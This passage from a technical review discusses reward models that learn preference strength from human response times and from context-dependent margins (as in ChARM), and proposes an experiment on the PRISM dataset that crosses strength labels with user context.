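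However, the formula requires averages over several people with the same tastes answering the same comparison. Dividing each of one person's choices by the time it took and averaging the results across comparisons gives a different number. To apply the method to a new user, a developer would have to know who shares that user's tastes, which is much of the context the model is supposed to infer. Asking the user each question several times would avoid this, but few users would put up with it.

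The researchers tested the idea on simulated people and on 42 real people who chose between foods. In the table, "familiar" people resemble those in the training data and "new" people don't. The food experiment used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and varied the number of example choices.

| Test | Familiar, choices only | Familiar, with times | New, choices only | New, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
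| Simulated, one-layer network | 93.6% | 87.8% | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| Simulated, GPT-2 | 92.5% | 90.5% | 69.4% | 87.5% |
| Food, 4 examples | 60.6% | 63.3% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| Food, 8 examples | 67.9% | 68.1% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| Food, 16 examples | 67.5% | 71.0% | 63.1% | 70.5% |

In the simulations, response times greatly improved accuracy for new people but lowered it for familiar ones. The simulated times came from the same drift-diffusion model as the theory, so the result for real people is more important. With real people and 16 examples, response times raised accuracy for new people by 7.4 points and almost closed the gap with familiar people.

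This is encouraging, but the task was much easier than inferring a user's taste in text. Each option gave the participant one of two foods at random, and the model's input included that participant's ratings of the foods. The model only had to learn how the person combined those ratings, for example whether one disliked food spoiled an option. Only a small subset of the 42 participants served as the new people. The evidence for text is less favourable, because the response times that ResponseRank used from MultiPref worked no better than a random order.

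Grades might be a more practical signal. Wang and colleagues store earlier comparisons in the network's weights, and their method treats strong and weak preferences alike. Multiplying each weight change by the user's grade would be an easy way to make strong preferences count for more, but their experiments use only the winner of each comparison.

### Margins that depend on context

Context could also help a model estimate strength. For role-playing chatbots, Fang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *ChARM*, calculate a margin for each pair from the probabilities of the two responses:

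M = log p(chosen | x) − log p(rejected | x)

Here x is the model's input, including the character's description and the conversation so far. The language model inside the reward model can still predict text, and it provides the probabilities. If the character is described as curt, a one-line reply should become more probable and a warm paragraph less so. When the one-line reply is the chosen response, this increases the margin.

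The reward model then trains with the ordinary margin loss, −log σ(Δ − M), plus a small term that preserves its ability to generate text. At a reward gap Δ of 1, the gradient of the margin loss with respect to Δ has magnitude 0.73 for a margin M of 2, 0.27 for a margin of 0, and 0.05 for a margin of −2. Training therefore concentrates on pairs where the language model agrees with the annotator.

This protects against mislabelled pairs, but it also gives little weight to preferences that the language model hasn't learned yet. If the model hasn't learned that a curt character should give a curt answer, the pair that could teach it this gets a negative margin and has little influence.

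The margin is also a questionable measure of strength. A response can be improbable because it is original or because it is long. The published formula adds the log-probabilities of all the tokens. If every token has a log-probability of −1.5, a chosen response of 40 tokens and a rejected one of 60 have a margin of 30, even though both are equally probable per token. Averaging over tokens would fix the length problem.

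Fang and colleagues trained separate reward models to judge how well a reply fits the character's background and how appealing it is. The table shows agreement with human preferences, averaged over characters from the training data and new ones.

| Training | Fits the character | Appealing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 56.5% | 55.1% |
| Margin only | 65.0% | 61.5% |
| Margin and writing term | 68.6% | 66.4% |
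| Margin, writing term and extra data | 69.4% | 68.2% |

The paper reports a 13-point improvement over plain Bradley-Terry, but that includes the effects of the writing term and the extra data. The margin on its own added 8.5 and 6.4 points. The baseline was also weak, with 50.8% and 52.0% accuracy on new characters, hardly better than guessing.

A later version of the work, *Act-Adaptive Margin* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), describes two forms of the margin and reports much smaller gains over Bradley-Terry, of 4.85% on role-playing and 2.95% on general tasks. These figures are probably a better guide to what the method can do, although the tests differ.

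Neither set of results shows that the margin needs context to work. Calculating each margin with a different character's description would test this. If accuracy stayed the same, the benefit would have to come from the general plausibility of the text. *APLOT* (2025) also adapts the margin to each pair, to focus training on harder examples.

### Testing strength and context together

No study covered here varies human strength labels and context together and compares the results with plain Bradley-Terry. RewardAnything comes closest. Removing the principles lowered its accuracy on RABench from 81.9% to 67.4%, and replacing the graded training signal with one that rewarded only exact matches lowered it to 78.2%.

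That comparison doesn't isolate strength, because the graded signal also gave partial credit for scores that were nearly right. Yu and colleagues didn't remove both at once, so we can't tell from the results whether strength matters more when the model knows the context. The labels also came from language models.

A proper test would train four reward models from the same language model on the same pairs. The accuracies in this table are invented to show the calculation.

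| Training labels | No context | With context |
|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 60% (plain Bradley-Terry) | 70% |
| Winner and strength | 61% | 74% |

In this example, strength adds 1 point without context and 4 points with it. The 3-point difference is the interaction, the part of the gain that appears only when the model has both strength and context.

Context might make strength more useful by letting the model separately learn strong preferences from users with opposite tastes, which would otherwise partly cancel out. But if the context already shows which preferences are strong, as a nut allergy would in a question about recipes, the strength grades might add nothing. Accuracy could also miss a benefit of strength, because context may already determine which response wins, leaving strength to improve only the sizes of the reward gaps. The test should therefore also measure calibration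 on individual choices, after fitting a separate temperature for each model.

Two controls would help to rule out other explanations:

- Shuffle each user's strength labels among that user's own comparisons. This keeps the user's grading habits but removes the information about which preferences were strong.
- Give each user someone else's profile. The input stays about as long, but the context is wrong.

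Small interactions are hard to detect because the estimate combines the errors of four results. If accuracy is about 70% and the four errors are independent, an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point interaction would require roughly 16,000 test comparisons. Testing all four models on the same comparisons should reduce that number, but the researchers would also need to repeat training to measure variation between runs.

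PRISM may be the best existing dataset for this. *PEARL* (2026) describes it as the only public dataset that combines user identities, stated preferences, numerical ratings and several responses per prompt. PRISM's 1,500 participants rated responses from 1 to 100, so the difference between two ratings could serve as the strength label, after adjusting for how each person uses the scale. *PEARL* keeps only 18.5% of the interactions, partly because it excludes those with similar ratings. A test of strength would need to include interactions with similar ratings, because they contain the weak preferences.

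The researchers should also test the models on people who weren't in the training data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) does this by dividing 1,287 PRISM users into two equal groups, one for training and one for testing how well a model adapts to new people.

The same data could show whether strength helps to infer context. One model would get a new user's earlier comparisons with only the winners marked, and the other would also get the ratings. If strength helps, the second model should need fewer comparisons to predict that user's other choices equally well.
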